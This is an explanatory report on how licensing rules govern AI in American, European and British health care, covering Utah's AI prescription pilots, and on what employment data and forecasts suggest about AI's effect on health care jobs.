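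Being the named prescriber may not put much of a doctor's career at risk. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce several conduct rules against doctors who were only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Patients can still sue, and companies must carry insurance against AI's mistakes. The doctor's name therefore helps an injured patient find someone to hold responsible, but the state has given up part of its power to discipline that doctor.

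Some of the safeguards could add work for doctors. For three drugs that reduce blood clotting, the office proposed that patients see a doctor after about 90 days and then have reviews twice a year. It also had Doctronic remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from its list of about 190 medicines.

The pilot has not yet replaced doctors at the third step. In July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). The original 12 months had ended in October, so the state had presumably extended the agreement. After about three months of use, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page noted no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.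 According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging for routine cases, but a few months with a doctor checking every request can't show how often an unsupervised system would cause rare and serious harm.

### Where the rules have loosened

Utah has since begun testing AI that issues initial prescriptions as well as renewals. In September 2026 Nolla Health launched an app that examines photographs of an adult's face and prescribes creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third stage, physicians check only a weekly sample. The state describes stricter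 terms for such pilots, in which two physicians approve every prescription at first and the AI can work alone only after at least 95% agreement.

In another Utah pilot, AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by saying that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The state has about 40 more proposals to assess. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws" the legal lines between professions "all the time".

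A state can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out about the acne pilot. Federal law may treat the software as a medical device that needs FDA approval, and it might not recognize an AI system as a prescriber. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But the agency could change its position without any new law.

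U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would remove much of the uncertainty by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe, if the state chose to authorise it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. David Schweikert, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill in January 2025, and it was still in committee as of the last update to OurCongress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

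The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a bolder model law that would let states license companies' AI services to diagnose and treat patients without a human supervising or signing off on each case. Nonalgorithmic reports that if a state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence. It would get a full licence if it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The company's medical director, a physician, would not automatically be liable for the AI's decisions. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

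### Where they have tightened

Psychotherapists have gained the most from new restrictions. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing, and for notes if they review them, but may not let it talk with clients as a therapist would or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

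Illinois requires a person to conduct the therapy session, not just sign off on it, so a therapist can't supervise 50 chatbots and call the result therapy. But the law doesn't stop somebody from telling a general chatbot about a divorce, and it exempts self-help materials and peer support. It may therefore protect therapists better from products marketed as therapy than from other chatbots people use for the same purpose. Utah chose to regulate mental health chatbots in 2025 by limiting their use of personal information and requiring them to disclose that they are AI.

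Oregon passed a law in 2025 that prevents AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse", and California passed a broader one against AI that implies it has a health licence. These laws protect patients from being misled, but they protect hardly any nursing jobs, because a hospital could still buy the same software under another name.

The Doctors Not AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require a licensed professional to make any decision to refuse an insurance claim on medical grounds. According to Skeete's summary in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, the professional would have to evaluate the patient independently and could not presume that the AI was right. That would take far more time than signing the software's decision, so the wording of such a rule matters a good deal for employment.

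States are both loosening and tightening their rules on AI in health care. Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on the subject in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports that the AMA has adopted a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The AMA's October framework does, however, accept that a state might authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function. The AMA's disagreement with the Cicero Institute is therefore mainly about whether AI can hold a doctor's general authority, and less about whether it may ever act alone.

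### Europe and Britain

European rules also allow some software to work without a doctor. In 2022 ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk medical AI, but that requirement doesn't mean a doctor must check each result. Member states still decide who may practise medicine, so certification doesn't guarantee that a hospital can use a product without a doctor.

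In 2025, the body that advises England's health service on treatments recommended DERM, software that assesses possible skin cancers, for use in hospitals while researchers gather more evidence. The software can rule out cancer in some patients without a dermatologist looking at the image. The National Health Service pays most hospital doctors a salary, so it has less need than an American hospital to bill for a doctor's reading. If software saves a dermatologist an hour, the hospital can use that hour to shorten its waiting list.

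Signing a prescription may involve little work. An English doctor can authorise up to a year of repeat prescriptions at once, which a pharmacist then dispenses in batches. That one approval replaces several American-style renewals without AI. Britain also has looser rules on nurses' titles. The law protects "registered nurse" but not "nurse", although the government promised in 2025 to change this.

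### Protecting patients or protecting incomes

Doctors who defend these rules argue that nobody yet knows how unsupervised AI will behave with thousands of real patients. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who doesn't oppose AI prescribing, told ABC News that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Critics reply that the same rules keep doctors scarce and well paid, and that patients who can't get an appointment suffer as a result. The state's AI office cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

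Medical associations have often opposed letting nurse practitioners, who can diagnose and prescribe, work without a physician's supervision. In a randomised trial by Mundinger and colleagues, published in 2000, 1,316 patients received primary care from either physicians or nurse practitioners with the same authority. The two groups' health was similar after six months. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter limits on what nurse practitioners could prescribe were associated with higher pay for physicians and lower pay for nurse practitioners. The limits also raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no sign of fewer infant deaths or lower malpractice premiums.

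That looks like protection of incomes, at least in routine care. But David Chan and Yiqun Chen found otherwise in the emergency departments of veterans' hospitals, where the number of nurse practitioners on duty affected whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a physician. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer than physicians did, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospital admissions afterwards. Even so, the two groups overlapped considerably, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would do better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time.

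The value of a licence seems to depend on the task. A rule that only doctors may prescribe for stable blood pressure probably does more for doctors' incomes than for patients' health, while a rule that keeps a doctor in charge of an emergency may prevent harm. Nurse practitioners are an imperfect comparison for AI because they examine patients, and because one nurse practitioner's mistake harms a limited number of people. A faulty update to a prescribing system could repeat the same mistake for everyone who uses it. That risk is a good reason to test AI more carefully than a new clinician, but not to reserve a task for people once AI has passed the tests.

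Both sides of the current dispute have an interest in the outcome. The AMA represents the people whose work is at stake. In its bill, the Cicero Institute argues that regulation shouldn't serve the economic interests of traditional health professions, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill's limits on damages plainly serve those of AI companies. A rule's wording is a better guide to whom it protects than its supporters' motives are. For example, a rule requiring published results and insurance protects patients whether a person or an AI does the work, while one requiring a signature from a doctor who never looks at the case mostly protects the doctor's fee.

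### How long the rules could last

Medical rules can change quickly, as they did during the pandemic. Before 2020, Medicare paid for video visits mainly in rural areas, and patients usually had to go to a clinic to have one. The government dropped these limits in March 2020, and Medicare telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. States also let doctors treat patients across state lines, but most of those waivers later expired. Congress kept Medicare's changes in place through temporary extensions. They lapsed during the government shutdown of October 2025, and Congress then restored them.

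Patients and doctors both liked video visits, and doctors got paid for them. Automated prescribing would meet more resistance because it takes paid work away from doctors. The history of nurse practitioners may be a better guide to how long such resistance can last. Their first training programme opened in 1965, and six decades later only a little over half of US states let them practise without a physician's involvement.

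No single legislature could remove all the protections, because different people control them.

| Rule | What it mainly protects | Who would have to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing licence | A named doctor or other prescriber | State legislatures, and Congress or the FDA for a secure legal basis |
| Medicare's rule on scans | A radiologist's final reading | Federal health officials or Congress |
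| Malpractice law | Whoever reduces the insurer's risk | Courts and state legislatures |
| Illinois's therapy law | Sessions with a therapist | Illinois's legislature |
| California's nurse ratios | Number of nurses on a ward | California's legislature or health department |
| Medicaid's payment for visits | Aides' hours | Congress, federal officials and the states |
| Union contract | Jobs or duties at one employer | The union and the employer |

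A rule can also stay in force while the work it once required disappears. Utah's office already counts a prescription renewal as approved by a physician if the AI followed a protocol that physicians had set. A state could keep that requirement for 50 years and still let one doctor sign a hundred thousand prescriptions. If AI becomes cheaper than doctors and as safe, the time they spend on each signature will probably shrink first, because a regulator can let them review a smaller sample without asking a legislature to abolish the profession's privilege.

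Staffing ratios are harder to weaken in this way, since inspectors can count the nurses on a ward. But they cost more to keep, so they are vulnerable when money or staff are short, as the nursing home rule showed. Aides' hours are vulnerable for the same reasons. If a safe robot could do half of an aide's work, a state that pays for home care would have good reason to ask Congress for permission to buy fewer visits.

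Differences between state rules may slow automation. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that the smaller states are "not worth it". Some of the doctors protected longest may therefore be in thinly populated states, where patients already wait longest to see a doctor.

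## What employment data and forecasts show

American health care has kept hiring despite AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that total U.S. payrolls grew by only 15,000 jobs a month in 2025. Health care alone added 33,000 a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Standout healthcare sector gains backstop better-than-expected January jobs report*. The rest of the economy therefore lost about 215,000 jobs over the year.

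Health care job growth may be slowing. The sector added 17,000 jobs in November 2026, compared with an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). But monthly figures vary widely, and health care gained 82,000 jobs in January and lost 28,000 in February. The figures are also revised after they are published. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the whole economy's September and October figures.

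### Ageing, public money and AI

Much of the hiring has causes that predate language models. The first baby boomers are turning 80, and The Washington Post's *Health care jobs drive U.S. labor market growth* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of Americans over 80 will double by 2045. That is about 3.7% growth a year, while health care employment has been growing by about 1.9%. If people over 80 used a fifth of all care, for example, their growing numbers alone would raise demand by about 0.7% a year, more than a third of the rate of job growth. Rising house and share prices have also made many older people richer, and they spend some of the money on care.

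Hospital hiring also depends partly on public funding, since Medicare and Medicaid pay for roughly two fifths of American health care. A law that Congress passed in 2025 will cut federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years, and most of the cuts are still to come. If hospitals hire fewer people in 2028, it may be hard to tell whether reduced funding or AI was the cause.

Job growth has slowed at home health agencies, even though language models can do very little of an aide's work. The Washington Post reported early in 2026 that home health jobs had grown by roughly 20% since January 2020. But agencies employed only about 1% more people in February 2026 than a year before, according to figures from the trade publication Home Health Line. They added 12,900 jobs in February 2024, 4,100 in February 2025 and 700 in February 2026. AI is an unlikely cause of that slowdown, so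 a similar slowdown in hospitals wouldn't be good evidence that AI is displacing workers there.

Employment totals could also hide displacement. If AI eliminated 50,000 medical secretaries' jobs in a year, ordinary health care hiring would offset the loss in less than two months.

### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that private health care and social assistance will add more than 2.2 million jobs from 2025 to 2035, about 37% of all new jobs, because the population is ageing and chronic illness is becoming more common. That is about 18,000 jobs a month, well below the recent pace in health care alone. The bureau expects total employment to grow 3.5% over the decade, compared with 10.9% over the previous one. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports link slower job growth to a large drop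 in immigration.

Home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 of the new jobs, or about one in seven. The company 24 Hour Caregivers (2026), which employs such aides, puts the increase at about 18%, from 4.68 million to 5.52 million. The table gives the closest available figure for each of the other test occupations. The figures for 2024 to 2034 come from the older set, and the figure for counsellors comes from Becker's Hospital Review's *12 fastest-growing healthcare jobs by 2034*.

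| Test occupation | Closest projection | Group it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aides | +18% | Home health and personal care aides | 2025–35 |
| Registered nurses | +8.0% | All health practitioners and technicians | 2025–35 |
| Primary care physicians | +8.0% | Same group | 2025–35 |
| Medical coders | +8.0% | Same group | 2025–35 |
| Radiologists | +5% | Radiologists | 2024–34 |
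| Psychotherapists | +17% | Mental health and addiction counsellors | 2024–34 |
| Medical secretaries | −4.0% | All office and administrative workers | 2025–35 |

The figures for occupational groups are poor guides to some of these jobs. Medical coders and secretaries do similar work, but the government counts coders with nurses and doctors, and secretaries with office workers. The bureau does expect nursing to be among the occupations that add the most jobs. It also expects employment of nurse practitioners to grow by 41%, faster than in any other occupation, and they could take over some of primary care physicians' work.

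The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes little allowance for AI in health care. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the changes it expects from AI are in computing, the arts and media, business, sales, office work and legal services. Medical secretaries, who are classed as office workers, are the only test occupation in those groups.

For everything else, the bureau assumes that productivity will grow about as it has in the past. It acknowledges that AI could make productivity grow faster. If that happened equally in every industry, the projections wouldn't change, because the bureau also assumes that nearly everyone who wants a job will have one. The projections would change if productivity grew faster in some industries than in others, but the bureau says it has no data to estimate the differences. It warns that if technology advances much faster than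 before, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

The assumption about productivity matters a great deal, because

jobs needed = amount of care provided ÷ care provided per worker

Health care and social assistance is projected to add 2.2 million jobs over the decade, which is growth of 9.5%, or about 0.9% a year. If productivity there grew one percentage point a year faster than the bureau assumes, and people bought no more care than it expects, jobs would instead fall by about 1% over the decade. If care became cheaper or better, though, people might buy more of it, which would restore some or all of the projected gain.

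Anthropic compared the older projections with its own measure of AI use. For every extra ten percentage points of a job's work that Claude covers, the bureau's projected growth was only 0.6 points lower. Data entry keyers, with 67% coverage, would therefore have projected growth about four points lower than a job with no coverage. If AI were going to transform office work, the gap would likely be much bigger.

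### Whether AI is already costing young workers jobs

The most widely discussed evidence that AI affects employment concerns workers early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

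For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and about 110 in the other three fifths. The researchers therefore say that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

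Home health aides are in the less exposed group, with an exposure score of 0.07. The contrast between young aides and young office workers is what one would expect if language models were replacing beginners' work. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and they didn't cut base pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment fell in jobs where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks, but not in jobs where they mainly used it as an aid. If the same pattern holds in hospitals, job prospects are more at risk for newly trained medical coders than for newly qualified nurses.

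But the gap may have other causes. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything that hurt recent graduates would look like an effect of AI. In a set of firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had been to college reduced the difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0 points, which could have been due to chance. But the adjustment for education may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college.

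The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Anthropic used the government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment had risen among workers exposed to AI. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure against the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

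This comparison could have detected a difference as small as about one percentage point. But one percent of the most exposed quarter of workers is around 400,000 people, more than all the medical coders in the country. Even if hospitals dismissed every coder, the change might not show up.

The same survey gave some support to the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate, on average, after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and Anthropic found no such fall among older workers. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college. Those who gave up looking for work wouldn't count as unemployed, so hiring could have fallen without a clear rise in unemployment.

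### The dispute over timing

If language models caused AI-exposed jobs to deteriorate, the deterioration should have started after people began using them. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* tests this with three large datasets. Monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 cover people who lost jobs, about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles show which jobs graduates took, and university syllabuses show how much of the graduates' coursework overlapped with what language models can do.

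The risk of claiming unemployment benefits in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and then levelled off. People who graduated in 2021 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. Graduates whose courses overlapped more with AI's abilities found work faster after ChatGPT's release and earned more in their first highly exposed jobs, whereas one might expect the opposite if AI had made their education worthless.

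Interest rates are a plausible alternative cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and the gap in unemployment risk followed them closely. Exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect when the researchers left interest rates out, but it explained almost nothing more once they accounted for them.

This is strong evidence against treating November 2022 as the moment when AI began to hurt workers. It is weaker evidence about what has happened since, because the unemployment records stop in October 2025, sort workers into only 22 broad groups, and miss most graduates who have never had a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also argue that higher interest rates wouldn't explain why the decline was concentrated among young people and in jobs where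 AI was used mostly for automation.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* casts more doubt on AI's role. It finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young people without a degree, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. That suggests a general slump in hiring. But AI could also have had a smaller effect during the slump, and the widening gap since 2025 makes this combination more likely than either explanation alone.

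Health care may be a good place to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because its employers kept hiring while rates were high. If hospitals hired fewer young secretaries and medical coders in those years but as many young aides as before, interest rates would be a poor explanation for the decline.

### Displacement inside health care

There is little evidence that AI has displaced workers in health care. The clearest job losses are in similar work outside it. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%, in a year. Secretaries and administrative assistants lost about 31,000 jobs, but that figure excludes medical, legal and executive secretaries.

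Hospitals' call staff do much the same work as other customer service staff, so their jobs are probably at risk for the same reasons. The figures don't show how many of the lost jobs AI took over, because companies also cut jobs by moving call centres abroad and letting customers do more for themselves online. Similarly, the number of radio announcers has fallen by about 21% since 2022, but they were losing listeners to streaming long before language models arrived.

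Displacement among health care's office workers would also be easy to miss. Many medical coders and call staff work for outside billing companies, which employment statistics may not count as health care. If a hospital cancels a contract with one of these companies because the hospital's software can do the work, it lays off none of its own employees. Other hospitals may not replace secretaries who retire. The number of people starting work as coders and medical secretaries, including at outside companies, would therefore be a better measure of displacement than layoff announcements.

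### How well past forecasts did

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the bureau's projections for 2006 to 2016 correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78% of the time. They were right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 57% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The bureau also compared its projections with a simple model based on each occupation's existing share of employment. The table shows each method's total error, which is the sum of the differences between predicted and actual results for detailed occupations. Larger groups tend to have larger errors, so the last column is the most useful.

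| Occupations | Bureau's error | Simple model's error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.5 | 15.8 | 8% |
| Health practitioners and technicians | 0.44 | 0.59 | 25% |
| Health support workers | 0.28 | 0.32 | 13% |
| Office and administrative workers | 3.32 | 3.40 | 2% |

The bureau's research improved its projections more for health practitioners than for most other groups, perhaps because an ageing population makes demand for care easier to predict. It hardly improved them for office workers, the group most exposed to AI, which includes medical secretaries. Across all occupations, the improvement was small given how much research goes into the projections.

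In a 2025 paper, Maxim Massenkoff, one of the economists behind Anthropic's exposure measure, examined the forecasts in the bureau's Occupational Outlook Handbook, a guide for people choosing careers. According to Anthropic's summary, the forecasts usually got the direction of change right but added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line.

Forecasts that extend past trends depend on the period chosen. If home health jobs kept growing at their average rate since January 2020, they would increase by about 35% in ten years. At the rate of the year to February 2026, they would increase by about 11%. The bureau's projection of 18% for aides lies between the two.

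Forecasts based on what technology makes possible have tended to predict too much disruption. In the 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Anthropic notes that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Companies may have moved some of the work abroad, but not enough to make most of these occupations shrink.

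In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel looked at occupations that well-known writing on automation had named as especially vulnerable to robots and AI. He compared their employment growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18, along with projections to 2029. If newer machines were taking these jobs, losses should have sped up in the second period. Handel found little sign of such an acceleration overall.

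One reason job forecasts go wrong is that forecasters often treat a job title as if everyone who holds it did the same work. Some estimates counted three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers around town rather than hauling freight on highways. Hinton made a similar mistake about radiologists when he treated reading images as the whole job. Forecasters also tend to leave out population growth, which raises demand for most kinds of work.

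Blinder and Handel's examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts of job losses based on exposure alone. But Handel's employment data end in 2018, when no machine could hold a useful conversation with a patient or write up a visit. Frey and Osborne have also argued that the bureau's projections lag behind technology. If so, comparing vulnerable jobs with those projections would make automation look slower than it is.

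### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts about work. Anyone can predict future events on the Metaculus website, which scores them for accuracy. Five professional forecasters with strong records also answer the hub's questions and explain their reasoning. The main forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions.

The forecasters expect total US employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. A 4% fall from the bureau's figure of 170.3 million jobs would leave about 163.5 million, nearly 13 million fewer than the 176.2 million the bureau projects. The forecasters still expect median pay to grow, but they also expect unemployment among new graduates to nearly double by 2035.

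Metaculus treats the government's projections as roughly what would happen with little or no AI, so it attributes most of the difference to AI. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the projections include ordinary technological progress and some effects of AI on office work. The bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projected job total couldn't show mass unemployment even if its economists expected it.

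For individual occupations, the forecasters mostly follow the exposure scores. They expect large job losses among lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers. They expect only a mild decline for teachers, despite their high exposure, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. For warehouse workers, they expect larger losses than the scores suggest, because robots may start to replace them by 2035 even though their exposure to language models is low.

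Both exceptions have parallels in health care. Psychotherapists resemble teachers if clients want a person in the room. Aides do physical work, as warehouse workers do, but robots can work much more easily in a warehouse than in a client's bathroom, so warehouse jobs should be automated first. Metaculus forecasters expect Washington State's health care sector, which employs 13% of residents, to keep growing through 2027 with little effect from AI.

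### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree partly about how quickly AI will improve. One professional forecaster on Metaculus thinks that if AI stopped getting much better, its effects would be "wide and shallow" and most workers who lost jobs would find others. Another expects AI to create ways of replacing labour faster than people find new uses for it. Metaculus has asked for separate forecasts that assume AI stays at roughly its 2026 level. Comparing these with the main forecasts should show how much of the expected job loss depends on future progress.

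Forecasters who agree about the technology can disagree about how quickly employers will use it. One points out that the number of people processing photographs took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. New companies built around AI may also need several years to take customers from older ones. In health care, licensing and payment rules could slow adoption further.

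Forecasters also disagree about whether demand will make up for lost work. One Metaculus forecaster expects cheaper services and tasks that still need a person to limit job losses in 2030, but thinks AI will have improved too much by 2035 for these effects to compensate. Someone who expects the effects to last could accept every forecast of AI's abilities and still predict more jobs.

Forecasters' good record can't settle these disagreements, because it comes from a period when technology was changing gradually. The bureau's evaluation covers hundreds of occupations but only one decade, so the results aren't independent of one another. The 2007–2009 recession lowered growth in nearly all of the occupations, and average growth was 3.6% instead of the 10.4% the bureau had projected. Highly capable AI could likewise make forecasts for many occupations wrong at the same time.

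Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a breakthrough that ends an occupation's trend. Someone who always predicts that the trend will continue has a 60% chance of going ten years without a serious mistake. After ten such years, they would look like an excellent forecaster, but the chance of a breakthrough the next year would still be 5%, or higher if AI were improving faster than before.

When Metaculus forecasters have said that something was 70% likely, it has happened about 70% of the time, but most of those forecasts looked much less far ahead than the ones for 2035. Nobody yet knows whether people who are good at predicting next year's events can also predict employment a decade ahead.

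The bureau publishes new projections every year, so it can adjust its forecasts if hiring starts to change. People who choose a career that requires long training can't correct a mistake as easily. A student who starts medical school in 2027 and becomes a radiologist will finish training in 2036 or 2037, after the last year the current projections cover.
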